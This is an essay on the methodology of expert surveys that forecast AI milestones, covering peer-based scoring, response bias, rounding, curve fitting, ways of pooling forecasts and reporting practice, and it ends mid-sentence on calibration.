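The proof needs strong assumptions. The panel must be large, and its members must start with the same beliefs about how opinion might be divided. People who share an opinion must draw the same conclusion from it about everyone else, and people with different opinions must draw different conclusions. Respondents must also want the highest expected score and expect the others to be honest. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which adapts the method to language models, explains that Prelec gave a second formula for groups as small as three, which leaves out the answers of the two people being compared. The assumption about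 shared starting beliefs is harder to relax, and Lehmann points to published data in which respondents' starting beliefs often differ widely.

The format is also a problem for AI surveys because respondents must pick from a list of answers, which brings back the forced choice that probability questions avoid. Organisers could ask whether each person's probability is at least 10 percent, at least 20 percent and so on, but they would need a series of questions for each date.

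Few respondents could follow the formula, so experimenters usually just tell them that honest answers earn the most. This statement alone clearly affects answers. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec that Lehmann reviews, people asked about a hypothetical donation said they would give 77 percent of their earnings, while people who had to donate real money gave 44 percent. Another group, also asked about a hypothetical donation but told that honest answers would earn more, said 47 percent. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" because it depends on respondents trusting the statement, whether or not anyone calculates a score. He objects that the statement may be false, since honest answers earn the most only if the formula's assumptions hold.

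Weaver and Prelec also ran an experiment without the statement, in which participants saw only their score after each answer. Participants claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the experiment went on. This is some evidence that the formula itself encourages honesty, at least when people get immediate feedback.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which works with ordinary numerical forecasts. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two groups that cannot communicate with each other. Each person's payment depends on how close their forecast is to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully has reason to do the same, because her own best estimate is then a good guess at their median.

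The 2021 experiment in which prizes for accuracy improved short-range forecasts also included 428 people who competed to match a panel of forecasters with strong records. Their median error was −0.52, almost the same as the −0.53 of the group competing on accuracy, and clearly better than that of the group whose prizes were random. They spent about as long on the survey as the accuracy group, but did slightly worse on a second measure that used all five quantiles of each forecast (−0.51 against −0.61, *p* = 0.03).

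Lehmann points out that participants in the experiment tried to match a panel that they could assume knew better than they did, and whose members were competing on real outcomes. The experiment therefore did not test two similar groups predicting each other. The questions were also about outcomes only four weeks away, so the result provides little evidence about AI forecasts for 2047.

Karger and colleagues then tried the full design on questions that nobody could resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would affect US deaths from Covid. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

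The forecasters were less successful at predicting the number of deaths, which could be checked. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, but the US reported almost 379,000 in 2020 and about 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Peer-based scoring may not have caused the error, since the same people might have been just as wrong under another scheme. But close agreement between two teams about policies is weak evidence that either team is right.

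Nineteen participants completed an anonymous questionnaire afterwards. Seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though by only about 15 percent on average.

### Choice matching

Choice matching, which Cvitanić, Prelec and two co-authors proposed in 2019, pairs an uncheckable question with a checkable one. An AI survey could ask whether high-level machine intelligence will exist by 2060 and ask for a forecast of next year's best FrontierMath score. Each respondent's payment would depend partly on the accuracy of their own FrontierMath forecast and partly on the average accuracy of everyone who gave the same answer about 2060. A sceptic who thinks other sceptics are better at forecasting the benchmark therefore has no financial reason to pose as an optimist.

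The method fails if respondents don't see a connection between the two questions. Lehmann describes a study in Warsaw that paired people's willingness to pay for solar panels with donations to reforestation. Only 54 percent of the people asked thought the two would rise together, and 25 percent expected the opposite. AI researchers might disagree just as much about whether a mathematics benchmark is related to the automation of every task.

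### Could everyone settle on the wrong number?

The main objection to peer-based scoring is that a group can get the maximum score by agreeing on a false answer. Lehmann reviews a 2014 experiment in which Gao and co-authors had online workers play a simple peer-scored game many times. The players soon coordinated on untrue answers that paid better, while a comparison group on a flat fee answered more truthfully. However, coordination was easy in this game because players could see what each combination of answers paid and had many rounds to learn. Honest answers also took no effort. An AI survey asks each question only once, and answering it takes thought.

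Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem with an example in which three forecasters predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, no forecaster gains by changing their answer alone.

Their main reply is that one forecaster known to work hard can break the deadlock. If the others know that this person will do the modelling regardless, and expect that their own modelling would give the same result, 500 million is the only stable answer. They also propose large teams, which make it less likely that information is left out on the assumption that the other side has missed it. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about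 0.5 percent. To discourage cheating and laziness, they suggest keeping team membership anonymous and giving prizes for the best written reasons.

These replies work less well when everybody already knows a published number. Karger and colleagues also analyse a forecaster who wants both to be right and to be close to the average forecast, and conclude that she should report her best estimate. But their model assumes that she has only her own evidence, whereas AI researchers have seen earlier surveys.

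Suppose all the respondents know of a published median of 2047, and one researcher's own evidence points to 2035. If she gives the two equal weight, her honest estimate is 2041. But she knows that the other respondents will also lean towards 2047, so she expects their average to be later than 2041 and moves her answer later too. If everyone reasons this way, the weight that each person puts on their own evidence is

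(1 − *r*)*w* / (1 − *rw*),

where *w* is the weight it has in an honest estimate, and *r* is the share of the person's motivation that comes from matching others. With *w* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.8, the weight falls to one sixth, and the researcher answers 2045. As *r* approaches 1, everyone's answer approaches 2047, whatever they privately know.

Peer scoring can draw panellists' answers together without any collusion, and the organisers might mistake the result for a growing consensus. To detect this, they could pay a random half of the panel a flat fee and include some questions that resolve within a year. If the peer-scored half's answers are closer together than the flat-fee half's but no more accurate on those questions, the payment probably caused the extra agreement.

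The choice of whom to match also affects the answers. LEAP's forecasters with strong records expect slightly less AI progress than its experts do. If the institute paid the experts to match those forecasters, the gap would probably shrink even if nobody changed their mind.

### What LEAP has planned

Murphy and colleagues did not use peer-based scoring in LEAP's first three waves. They planned to try it in later waves, and the institute was running experiments to choose a method, with reciprocal scoring and choice matching among the candidates. They also expect to use something similar when a question comes due without usable data and they must ask the panel for its best estimate.

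Lehmann advises against using peer-based methods in research, policy or business yet, because he finds the evidence for them "sparse and weak". It is therefore sensible to test them first. One encouraging experiment is by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, who fully explained a peer-based bet to participants. Participants had to work out which of two boxes was the right one, and could do extra unpaid tasks to get more clues. Those with peer-based bets did more of these tasks than those on a flat fee, but fewer than those betting on the correct answer. This suggests that a comparison with other people's answers can make respondents work harder.

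*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range risks. It argues that better judgments would be very valuable even if the gains extended only one to five years ahead. Such gains may be enough for pandemic policy, but they would leave most of the uncertainty about a milestone in the 2040s unresolved.

### Trusting people who forecast next year well

The other option is to identify people who forecast well over short periods and give their long-range forecasts more weight. Distinguishing skill from luck takes about 100 separate questions, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. LEAP asks five or six a month, so it would need about a year and a half to ask that many, and the answers would take longer to arrive. If AI outcomes are correlated, 100 questions about AI provide less evidence of skill than 100 on unrelated subjects.

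Skill at one-year forecasts also has to carry over to twenty-year forecasts. Someone may predict next year's benchmark scores well by extending a trend, but extending trends will help less if a distant milestone depends on methods that nobody has invented. Only long-range outcomes can directly test whether the skill carries over.

Researchers can already check whether people who forecast the near future accurately hold different long-range views. According to Murphy and colleagues, Kučinskas and co-authors analyzed the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks and found no correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term beliefs. LEAP's data on the public also show little connection. The institute had earlier scores for 832 of these respondents on 24 questions about events less than six months away. The more accurate half expected less AI progress than the other half on 28 percent of 68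 forecasts and more on 22 percent, with no detectable difference on the rest.

These results suggest that giving accurate forecasters more weight would not move the long-range answers consistently in either direction, but with only 24 questions to judge from, luck could have hidden a real difference. The results also don't show that short-range skill is useless for long-range forecasts. LEAP should have better evidence as its questions for 2027 and 2030 resolve.

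### Forecasting for an audience

Forecasters may also benefit from their answers in ways that the organisers don't control. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists whose employers value publicity as well as accuracy. In the model, a correct forecast brings more publicity when few others made it.

Suppose 100 forecasters all believe there is a 20 percent chance of recession, a 50 percent chance of slow growth and a 30 percent chance of a boom, and that those who turn out to be right share the publicity equally. If everyone predicts slow growth, anyone who switches to recession trades a 50 percent chance of a hundredth of the publicity for a 20 percent chance of all of it. People will keep switching until 20 predict recession, 50 predict slow growth and 30 predict a boom. An outsider would then see deep disagreement, even though all 100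 forecasters hold the same beliefs.

Laster, Bennett and Geoum studied 20 years of American growth forecasts and found that forecasters' distance from the average varied with their employer's industry, as the model predicts.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, show that the wish to look well informed can instead pull a forecast toward the published one. The researcher in the earlier example has an honest estimate of 2041, halfway between the published 2047 and the 2035 that her own evidence suggests. If she reports 2041 and her audience takes it at face value, they can infer that her evidence pointed to 2035. But she expects the true date to be around 2041, so she would look better informed if they thought her evidence had pointed there. She can give that impression by forecasting 2044, halfway between 2047 and 2041. Once audiences expect this, they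 correct for it, and in the model forecasts then become less precise instead of biased.

The desire for a good reputation can therefore make forecasts more varied or more alike. In both models, the audience knows who made each forecast and later sees whether it was right. But ESPAI and LEAP report mainly group figures, and a forecast for 2047 may not be tested until the forecaster's career is over. Reputation probably affects what AI researchers say in public more than what they enter in a survey, but I know of no experiment that has compared the two.

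### Answers that take a side

Respondents may also use an answer to express an attitude. Someone who wants AI regulated might give an early date to convey alarm, and someone tired of hype might answer "never". Murphy and colleagues list this as one of the difficulties with all such surveys.

The experiments on donations show that people sometimes give answers that make them look good when honesty isn't rewarded. In another experiment that Lehmann reviews, 81 percent of students said they would vote to donate to a public good when the vote was hypothetical, but only 40 percent did when it was real. But the students were describing their own conduct, and no date for an AI milestone so obviously makes the person giving it look good.

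AI researchers' employers, shareholdings or causes may bias their forecasts, but this is only suspected. Leaders of AI companies publicly predict much faster progress than LEAP's median expert, and Murphy and colleagues suggest that financial incentives may influence such statements. But the leaders may also have seen unpublished results, or may have joined the industry because they already expected rapid progress. Within LEAP, the forecasts of industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists differ little. This counts against a large effect of employment, although opposite biases could cancel out if some employees predict early dates to attract investors and others predict late ones to avoid regulation.

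Survey organizers could test for such motives by telling a random half of respondents that their forecasts will be published under their names, and promising the other half that only averages will be published. They could ask about shareholdings and campaigning only after collecting the forecasts, so that these questions don't influence the forecasts. If named forecasts differed from private ones mainly among people with a stake, that would be good evidence that those people shade their public forecasts.

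### Who chooses to answer

Even if everyone answers honestly, the people who reply may differ from those who don't. Of the 4,013 people on the Forecasting Research Institute's expanded lists of experts for LEAP, 280 (7 percent) completed at least one survey. The share was 11 percent among policy specialists and 3.5 percent among people in industry. Other panelists joined through referrals.

Respondents resembled the people invited in experience and academic prominence, but differed in two ways that could affect their views on AI:

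| Group | Share of invitees | Share of respondents | Share after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Employed at a leading AI laboratory | 18% | 8% | 16% |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and many of its supporters work on risks from AI. The institute defined ties to the movement broadly, counting anyone who works on AI safety or whose employer has received funding connected to the movement.

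To correct the imbalance, Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to respondents from groups with high response rates and more to those from groups with low response rates. They also adjusted for age, experience, gender, education and continent, and the main results hardly changed.

One would expect a small change even if the groups disagreed. Suppose respondents with ties to effective altruism give a milestone a 40 percent chance on average, and everyone else gives it 30 percent. Reducing the first group from 28 to 14 percent of the sample lowers the overall average by only 1.4 points, from 32.8 to 31.4 percent.

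Reweighting assumes that the people who replied from each group are typical of that group. If laboratory staff who expect the fastest progress are too busy to take part, doubling the weight of their colleagues who did reply will not recover the missing views, and it will make the result depend more on a small number of people. Weighting also cannot represent people whom the institute never invited. Panelists who drop out can create a new imbalance. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23 percent between the first wave and the second, but by only 4 percent between the second and the third.

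ESPAI faces the same problem on a larger scale. About 15 percent of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part. Grace and colleagues limited what people could learn about the survey's content before agreeing to take it, so that those with strong views would not be especially likely to join. They also checked for bias in who took the survey and who answered each question, and found no significant signs of it. In the 2016 round, respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than non-respondents. Murphy and colleagues note that such researchers tended to expect human-level AI sooner.

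Checks like these can compare researchers who reply with those who don't on things the organisers know about both groups, such as citations, but not on their beliefs about AI. Suppose 60 percent of the 15 percent who reply think a milestone is more likely than not by 2047. Without any assumption about the rest, the share of all contacted researchers who think so could be anywhere from 9 percent, if none of the rest agree, to 94 percent, if they all do.

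The true figure is very unlikely to be near either extreme, but a follow-up survey could narrow the range. The organisers could choose a few hundred non-respondents at random, offer them a much larger fee and ask a single one-minute question. If most of them replied and their forecasts matched the original ones, selection would be a much smaller worry.

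## From raw answers to one distribution

Some of the raw answers to a survey are rounded, some contradict each other, and some come from people who had no idea what to answer. To turn them into one published curve, analysts interpret each answer, fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Some of the choices they make along the way hardly affect the result, while others move the headline date by decades.

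### What a round number can mean

A respondent who writes 3 percent has probably rounded to the nearest 1 percent, but one who writes 30 percent may have rounded to the nearest 1, 5 or 10. According to Manski, people tend to answer in steps of 1 percent near the ends of the scale and in steps of 5 or 10 elsewhere, with an extra cluster of answers at 50 percent.

Manski and Molinari, in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), proposed inferring how coarsely a person rounds from their other answers. They looked at all the percent-chance answers each respondent gave in the 2006 HRS. If a respondent says 3 or 47 elsewhere, they are using the whole scale and their 30 probably means 30, but if they only give multiples of ten, it could mean anything from 25 to 35.

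| Finest answer the person gave | Share of respondents | What their "30" could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Not a multiple of 5 | 12% | 29.5 to 30.5 |
| A multiple of 5 | 51% | 27.5 to 32.5 |
| A multiple of 10 | 26% | 25 to 35 |

A small group of respondents used only 0, 50 and 100, so an answer of 50 from one of them could reflect a belief anywhere from 25 to 75.

In *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018) extended the method to seven rounds of the HRS. They found that about half of respondents rounded less near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5 percent did the opposite. They therefore classified each person's rounding separately for the tails (below 25 and above 75) and the centre. They also classified it by subject, since people may round more when asked about the economy than about their own health. They then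 replaced each answer with the range of beliefs that could have produced it. People with more education and higher cognitive scores tended to round less.

The HRS asks 22 to 38 such questions in a round, so analysts have many answers from each person. ESPAI asks each respondent about only a few milestones, and half the respondents answer in years, which they round to 5, 10, 20 and 50. LEAP gives analysts more answers per person than ESPAI does, because its panelists answer five or six new questions a month.

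Rounding has little effect on an average. Some people round up and others down, and even if everyone rounded to the nearest ten, the average could not be off by more than five percentage points. Rounding matters more for small probabilities. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten might report 4 percent as zero, and a reader worried about a milestone arriving within two years would want to know whether the answer was really zero.

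Analysts can also ask respondents whether they rounded. Manski and Molinari asked 552 members of an American internet panel for their chance of living to 75, then asked whether the answer was exact or rounded. Of these, 288 said they had rounded or approximated, and 248 of those, almost half the sample, had a range in mind, on average 17.6 points wide. Hudomiet and Willis (2012), in *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data*, are less sure how to use these ranges. It is unclear what people mean by "exact", and those who answered 50 did not give clearly wider ranges than those who answered 10 or 15, although one would expect them to be less certain.

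### Fifty percent, or no idea

People often answer 50 percent when they are unsure of the chances. Interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study ask anyone under 65 who gives a 50 percent chance of living to 75 whether dying before 75 and living to 75 are about equally likely, or whether they are "just unsure about the chances". About two-thirds say they are unsure, according to Hudomiet and Willis. In the 2002 round, 16 percent of respondents over 84 gave themselves a 50 percent chance of surviving at least another ten years, though few people that old do.

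Hudomiet and Willis explain these answers by supposing that people have a range of probabilities in mind and find some more plausible than others. On this account, people report the most plausible one, or 50 if none stands out. A model built on this idea reproduced the piles of answers at 0, 50 and 100, but a model that assumed people report the average of their range could not.

Gouret (2017), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, identified uninformative answers without a follow-up question. Much as it did for household income, the Survey of Economic Expectations asked respondents for the lowest and highest amounts that $1,000 in a share fund might be worth in a year, then for the percent chance that it would exceed each of four amounts. Someone who says the fund could fall to $600 at worst, and then gives a 50 percent chance that it will be worth more than $500, can't have used the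 same beliefs for both answers. Gouret predicted each person's first probability from their lowest and highest amounts and classed the answer as uninformative if it was too far from the prediction.

By this test, at least 65 percent of the answers of 50 percent were uninformative. But these made up at most 70 percent of all uninformative answers, so an analyst who deleted every 50 would lose some real forecasts and still keep many uninformative ones. The 65 percent figure comes from members of the public forecasting the stock market, and may be lower for AI researchers forecasting AI.

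An AI survey can borrow the HRS follow-up and then calculate how much the unsure answers matter. Suppose 20 percent of respondents answer 50 percent, two-thirds of them say they are unsure, and the other 80 percent of respondents give an average answer of 25 percent. The overall average is 30 percent with the unsure answers and about 27 percent without them. If the unsure respondents' true beliefs could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, the overall average could be anywhere from about 23 to 37 percent. In ESPAI, the median answer for high-level machine intelligence within 40 years was exactly 50 percent, and nobody asked the respondents who gave that answer what they meant by it.

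### Zeros, hundreds and contradictions

In *Subjective expectation of reaching age 85*, 28 percent of 5,379 respondents were certain they would live to 85, and 5 percent saw no chance of it. Hudomiet and Willis note that such answers, taken literally, can't be rational beliefs, except perhaps a zero from someone who is terminally ill. AI researchers give them too. More than a quarter of the ESPAI respondents who were asked about 2073 gave a 100 percent chance that machines would be able to do a retail salesperson's job by then.

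Most answers of 0% or 100% probably mean "hardly any chance" or "almost certain". Analysts should keep them, because dropping them would remove the most confident people from the sample. If a method can't handle 0% or 100%, analysts can substitute 1% and 99%, as long as they also show the result with 0.1% and 99.9%. An answer of 100% may be literally true in ESPAI, which still asks about some tasks that AI can already do.

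Contradictory answers are harder to correct. If a respondent gives a lower probability of reaching a milestone by a later date than by an earlier one, at least one number is wrong, but analysts usually can't tell which. They should correct an answer only when its meaning is clear, such as "2033" typed in a box for a number of years. Otherwise, they can either ask the respondent again or drop the answer.

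Dropping answers can bias a sample. In a Dutch internet survey described in *A short note on measuring subjective life expectancy*, the people excluded for inconsistent answers were more likely to be men and to have low incomes. The possible bias in ESPAI is small because the 196 people with falling probabilities were only 7 percent of the sample. Even if their true beliefs were 20 points higher than everyone else's, leaving them all out would lower the average by only 1.4 points.

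Murphy and colleagues also removed LEAP participants who both averaged under 15 minutes a survey and wrote fewer than ten words of explanation per forecast. This rule excluded 2 experts and 35 members of the public. Speed alone would have been a bad test of effort, because panelists who skip questions on which they have inside information finish early. Organisers should write rules like this before they see the forecasts, so that nobody can choose a rule for its effect on the date.

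### Three points and a curve with two parameters

Even clean answers cover only a few dates, so an analyst who wants a probability for any other year has to assume a curve. ESPAI needs a curve for every respondent to combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers.

They use a gamma curve, a standard choice for waiting times. It has two adjustable numbers, or parameters, so it can pass through any two of a respondent's three points but usually misses the third. The Weibull curve has the same limitation and is easier to work out by hand. Its formula is

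*F*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−(*t*/*λ*)*ᵏ*),

where *λ* stretches the curve in time and *k* sets its shape. It can be rearranged as

−ln(1 − *F*(*t*)) = (*t*/*λ*)*ᵏ*.

Suppose a person gives a milestone a 10 percent chance by 5 years, 50 percent by 20 and 90 percent by 150. The left side, −ln(1 − *p*), is 0.105 at 5 years and 0.693 at 20. Dividing the second value by the first removes *λ* and leaves 6.58 = 4*ᵏ*, so *k* is about 1.36. At 150 years the left side is then 0.693 × (150/20)^1.36, or about 10.7, so the curve gives a probability of 1 − *e*^−10.7, or about 99.998 percent, compared with the person's answer of 90 percent.

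The person saw a 1 in 10 chance that the milestone would take more than 150 years or never arrive. The curve makes that chance about 1 in 45,000, and it reaches 90 percent after only 48 years. Fitting the last two points instead moves the error to the beginning:

| | By 5 years | By 20 years | By 150 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person said | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Curve through the first two points | 10% | 50% | 99.998% |
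| Curve through the last two points | 26% | 50% | 90% |
| Curve with the lowest log loss | 16% | 41% | 92% |

ESPAI's analysts choose the curve with the smallest sum of squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. For this person, that curve passes almost exactly through the first two points and misses the third, at 150 years, by ten percentage points, which adds only 0.01 to the sum. Any curve that comes closer to the third point fits the first two badly enough to make the sum larger.

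In his 2024 reanalysis of ESPAI for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski found that when a gamma curve couldn't match all three of a respondent's answers, it often fitted two closely and missed the third by a wide margin. In the worst cases, the missed answer was always the 10 or the 90 percent point. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent, which multiplied the odds by 777. The typical fit was acceptable, but Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15 percent of the fits were extremely poor.

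Adamczewski argues that analysts should minimise the log loss instead. If the person said *p* and the curve says *q*, the log loss for that point is

−[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)].

If a person answers 90 percent, squared error penalises a fitted value of 99.998 percent about as much as one of 80 percent. Log loss penalises 99.998 percent about twenty times as heavily as 80 percent, because it leaves almost no chance for an outcome to which the person gave 10 percent. The last row of the table shows the log-loss fit, which misses all three answers but none of them badly. The case for log loss is strong for anyone studying individual forecasts, particularly their early and late ends.

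A more direct solution is to use a curve that passes through all three points. Adamczewski did this with a family of flexible curves he designed. The mathematics behind them is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves, so others can check the results.

None of these changes made much difference to the combined forecast, and neither did the other standard curves Adamczewski tried with both ways of measuring error. He does not fully understand why, though he notes that most of the original fits were acceptable. Averaging also helps to explain it. If 15 percent of respondents have curves that are ten points too high in some year, the average for that year is only 1.5 points too high.

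Fitting a better curve can't make up for information that the survey didn't collect. A Weibull curve multiplied by 0.9, which levels off at 90 percent, also matches the example person's three answers almost exactly. It describes someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance the milestone will never arrive, whereas the flexible curve might describe someone who thinks it could take 300 years. The standard gamma and Weibull curves both end at 100 percent, so fitting either one treats every respondent as certain that the milestone will eventually arrive.

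### Combining the experts

Suppose three experts give probabilities of 1, 20 and 60 percent for a milestone by 2045. An analyst could take the mean, 27 percent, the median, 20 percent, or the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 13 percent. To calculate the last, the analyst converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability.

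The three methods respond very differently when one expert changes their mind:

| Experts' probabilities | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 20%, 60% | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| 0.01%, 20%, 60% | 27% | 20% | 3% |
| 0%, 20%, 60% | 27% | 20% | 0% |
| 1%, 20%, 95% | 39% | 20% | 27% |

The mean hardly changes if an expert answers 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, though these are very different beliefs. The geometric mean of odds changes much more, which helps if the expert has good reasons for such a small number and hurts if the expert is overconfident or careless. A single answer of zero also makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts think.

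Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean of odds for ESPAI because, in almost every year, many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1, and many respondents had typed 0 or 100 themselves. Capping the extreme values makes the calculation possible, but the result then depends heavily on the cap. When Adamczewski set the cap at odds of about 1 to 10, the result was roughly the same as the ordinary mean. Using the ordinary mean is therefore rather like treating every probability below about 10 percent as 10 percent and every one above about 90 percent as 90 percent.

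Taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability, because a median depends only on how many experts fall on each side of a point. With means, the two methods generally give different curves.

The median can be unstable when experts fall into two camps. If 51 experts out of 100 say 5 percent and 49 say 95 percent, the median is 5 percent. If two of the sceptics switch to 95 percent, the median jumps to 95 percent, while the mean moves only from 49 to 51. Adamczewski found a similar split in ESPAI, where the probabilities given for full automation of labor by 2080 or 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100 percent.

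If a survey asks for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress, each person's three answers total 100 percent, but the medians for the three options may not. Murphy and colleagues use averages for such questions because averages keep the total at 100.

Averaging all the experts' curves gives the pooled distribution, which shows the full range of outcomes that the group considers possible. It isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Ranjan and Gneiting that averaging well-calibrated forecasts produces a forecast that is not well calibrated. (Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given an 80 percent chance happen 80 percent of the time.) To see how this can happen, suppose an event starts out as likely as not and two forecasters each have a separate clue that raises its chance to 80 percent. Together the clues imply

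(0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 94 percent,

but the average of the two forecasts is still 80. AI researchers read many of the same papers, so their clues overlap and the loss is probably smaller than this.

Nobody can yet show which method gives the best dates for distant milestones, because the outcomes aren't known. Adamczewski chose the median mainly for convenience and has very low confidence that it improves on the mean. The mean seems the better default for a survey of AI researchers, because it still reflects the minority view when opinion is split. The median is useful alongside it for describing the typical expert.

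### From 2047 and 2116 to 2073

Grace and colleagues average the probabilities and report the task and occupation questions separately. Adamczewski prefers to merge the two questions and take medians:

| | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

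The 50 percent date for occupations is the published figure. Adamczewski's table gives 2110 for the earlier method, which is a small difference compared with the others.

The 2047 and 2073 estimates use some of the same answers, so much of the 26-year difference comes from the analysis. Most of the difference seems to come from merging. Linear interpolation between the dates in the first two rows suggests that an equal mix of the two mean curves would reach 50 percent around 2080. Using medians and flexible curves would then move the date only about seven years earlier, to 2073.

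Medians have a much larger effect on the later dates. The merged forecast reaches 80 percent in 2103, earlier than either of the separate forecasts, which is odd for a combination of the two. This happens because the median ignores how far the doubters are from everyone else. A reader who saw only the bottom row would think AI researchers were much surer of automation by the early 2100s than the averages suggest.

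Adamczewski argues for merging mainly because of how people use the results. He says readers will remember one date, and will choose it themselves if the report doesn't provide one. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for at least one of the two milestones. Six of those gave only the earlier date, which was for tasks, and the seventh gave the dates for both tasks and occupations. He also points out that Grace and colleagues already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so they can't object to merging in principle.

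The two formats ask about the same event, but respondents may well see "every task" and "every occupation" as different events. If they do, 2073 is not a forecast of either. The date also depends on giving the two questions equal weight. Fewer people had answered the occupation question, so Adamczewski resampled its answers to give it the same weight. Another analyst could defend different weights and get a different date.

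Merging also hides the survey's best evidence about its reliability, because a reader who sees only 2073 can't tell that the two questions gave dates 69 years apart. It is better to report each question separately and put both dates in the same sentence, so that nobody can quote one without seeing the other. A merged date can follow if the report states the weights and describes the date as a summary of two questions.

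### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

A pooled distribution can be wide because each expert is unsure, or because the experts are individually confident but disagree. To separate the two, Murphy and colleagues use the law of total variance:

total variance = average variance within experts + variance of the experts' means.

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 20 percent of work hours in 2030 and another expects 40 percent, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average variance within experts is 10², or 100. Their means are each 10 points from the overall mean of 30, so the variance between experts is also 100. The total variance is 200, half from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement.

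The real panel is close to this example. Across all the LEAP questions that allowed people to express their uncertainty, 49 percent of the variance came from within experts and 51 percent from differences between them. The shares vary by question:

| Question | Within experts | Between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by AI, 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| Ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 53% | 47% |
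| Sales of new drugs that AI discovered, 2030 | 41% | 59% |
| Sales of new drugs that AI discovered, 2040 | 48% | 52% |

For work hours in 2030, the pooled distribution has a standard deviation of 22 points. If all the experts agreed on the mean but kept their own uncertainty, it would fall only to about 16 (the square root of 0.53 × 22²). A chart of the experts' best guesses leaves out each expert's own uncertainty. Some of the variance between experts may also come from rounding or from reading the question differently, rather than from real disagreement about AI.

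The split also depends on the curves fitted to the experts' answers. LEAP collects quartiles, and Murphy and colleagues fit a beta curve to them when the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, as a percentage does, or a gamma curve when it has only one limit. The standard forms of both curves have two parameters, so again they usually can't match three answers exactly. More seriously, the curve extrapolates beyond the outer quartiles, and the extreme values there strongly affect the variance.

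Suppose an expert's quartiles are 40, 50 and 60 percent. A flat distribution from 30 to 70 has those quartiles and a variance of about 133, while a bell curve with the same quartiles has a variance of about 220. If the variance between experts is 133, the experts' own uncertainty makes up 50 percent of the total variance under the flat distribution and 62 percent under the bell curve, even though the experts gave the same answers in both cases. The LEAP data therefore can't support a conclusion more precise than "roughly half", or a meaningful distinction between 49 and 51 percent.

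Murphy and colleagues also report two measures that don't require fitting a curve. For work hours in 2030, the middle half of the experts' median forecasts runs from 9 to 30 percent, which shows how much the experts disagree. The median expert's own quartiles, about 9 and 28 percent, show how uncertain a typical expert is. The pooled distribution reflects both disagreement and uncertainty, and its middle half runs from 7 to 35 percent.

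### What to publish

A newspaper will print one sentence about the survey, so the report should supply a good one. Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve instead of the 50 percent date alone. For the every-task question in ESPAI, such a sentence could be:

On average, AI researchers gave a 20 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2031, and an 80 percent chance by 2110. They gave much later dates when asked about every occupation instead of every task.

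The rest of the report should let readers check that sentence and redo the analysis:

- **The raw answers.** For each question and format, give the median and quartiles of what people typed, before any curve. Say how many answered exactly 0, 50 and 100.
- **The cleaning rules.** Say how many answers each rule changed or removed, and whether the main result differs without it.
- **The fit.** Name the curve and the measure of error, and report how far the fitted curves are from the stated answers, including the worst tenth.
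- **The combined curve under at least two methods.** If the mean and the median give dates decades apart, readers should see both.
- **The spread of opinion.** Adamczewski shades the middle half of the individual curves. In the merged data, this runs from 1 to 60 percent for 2048. The 95 percent confidence band in earlier ESPAI charts is much narrower, because it shows only how precisely the survey estimated the average, and a casual reader could mistake it for agreement among experts.
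- **The data and the code.** The original ESPAI analysis relied on a set of notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. Adamczewski rewrote it as open code, so anyone who prefers the mean to the median, or separate questions to merged ones, can change the setting and see what happens to the date.

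## Comparing the forecasts with what happened

Analysts need many outcomes to check calibration, that is, whether about 30 percent of the events given a 30 percent chance happened. A single outcome can't show whether 30 percent was a good forecast. Similarly, if respondents state their 10th and 90th percentiles, about 80 percent of outcomes should fall between them. A much lower share means the respondents were overconfident.

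Both checks need outcomes that are largely independent, but AI milestones tend to arrive early or late together. If *n* events have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, they provide only as much evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

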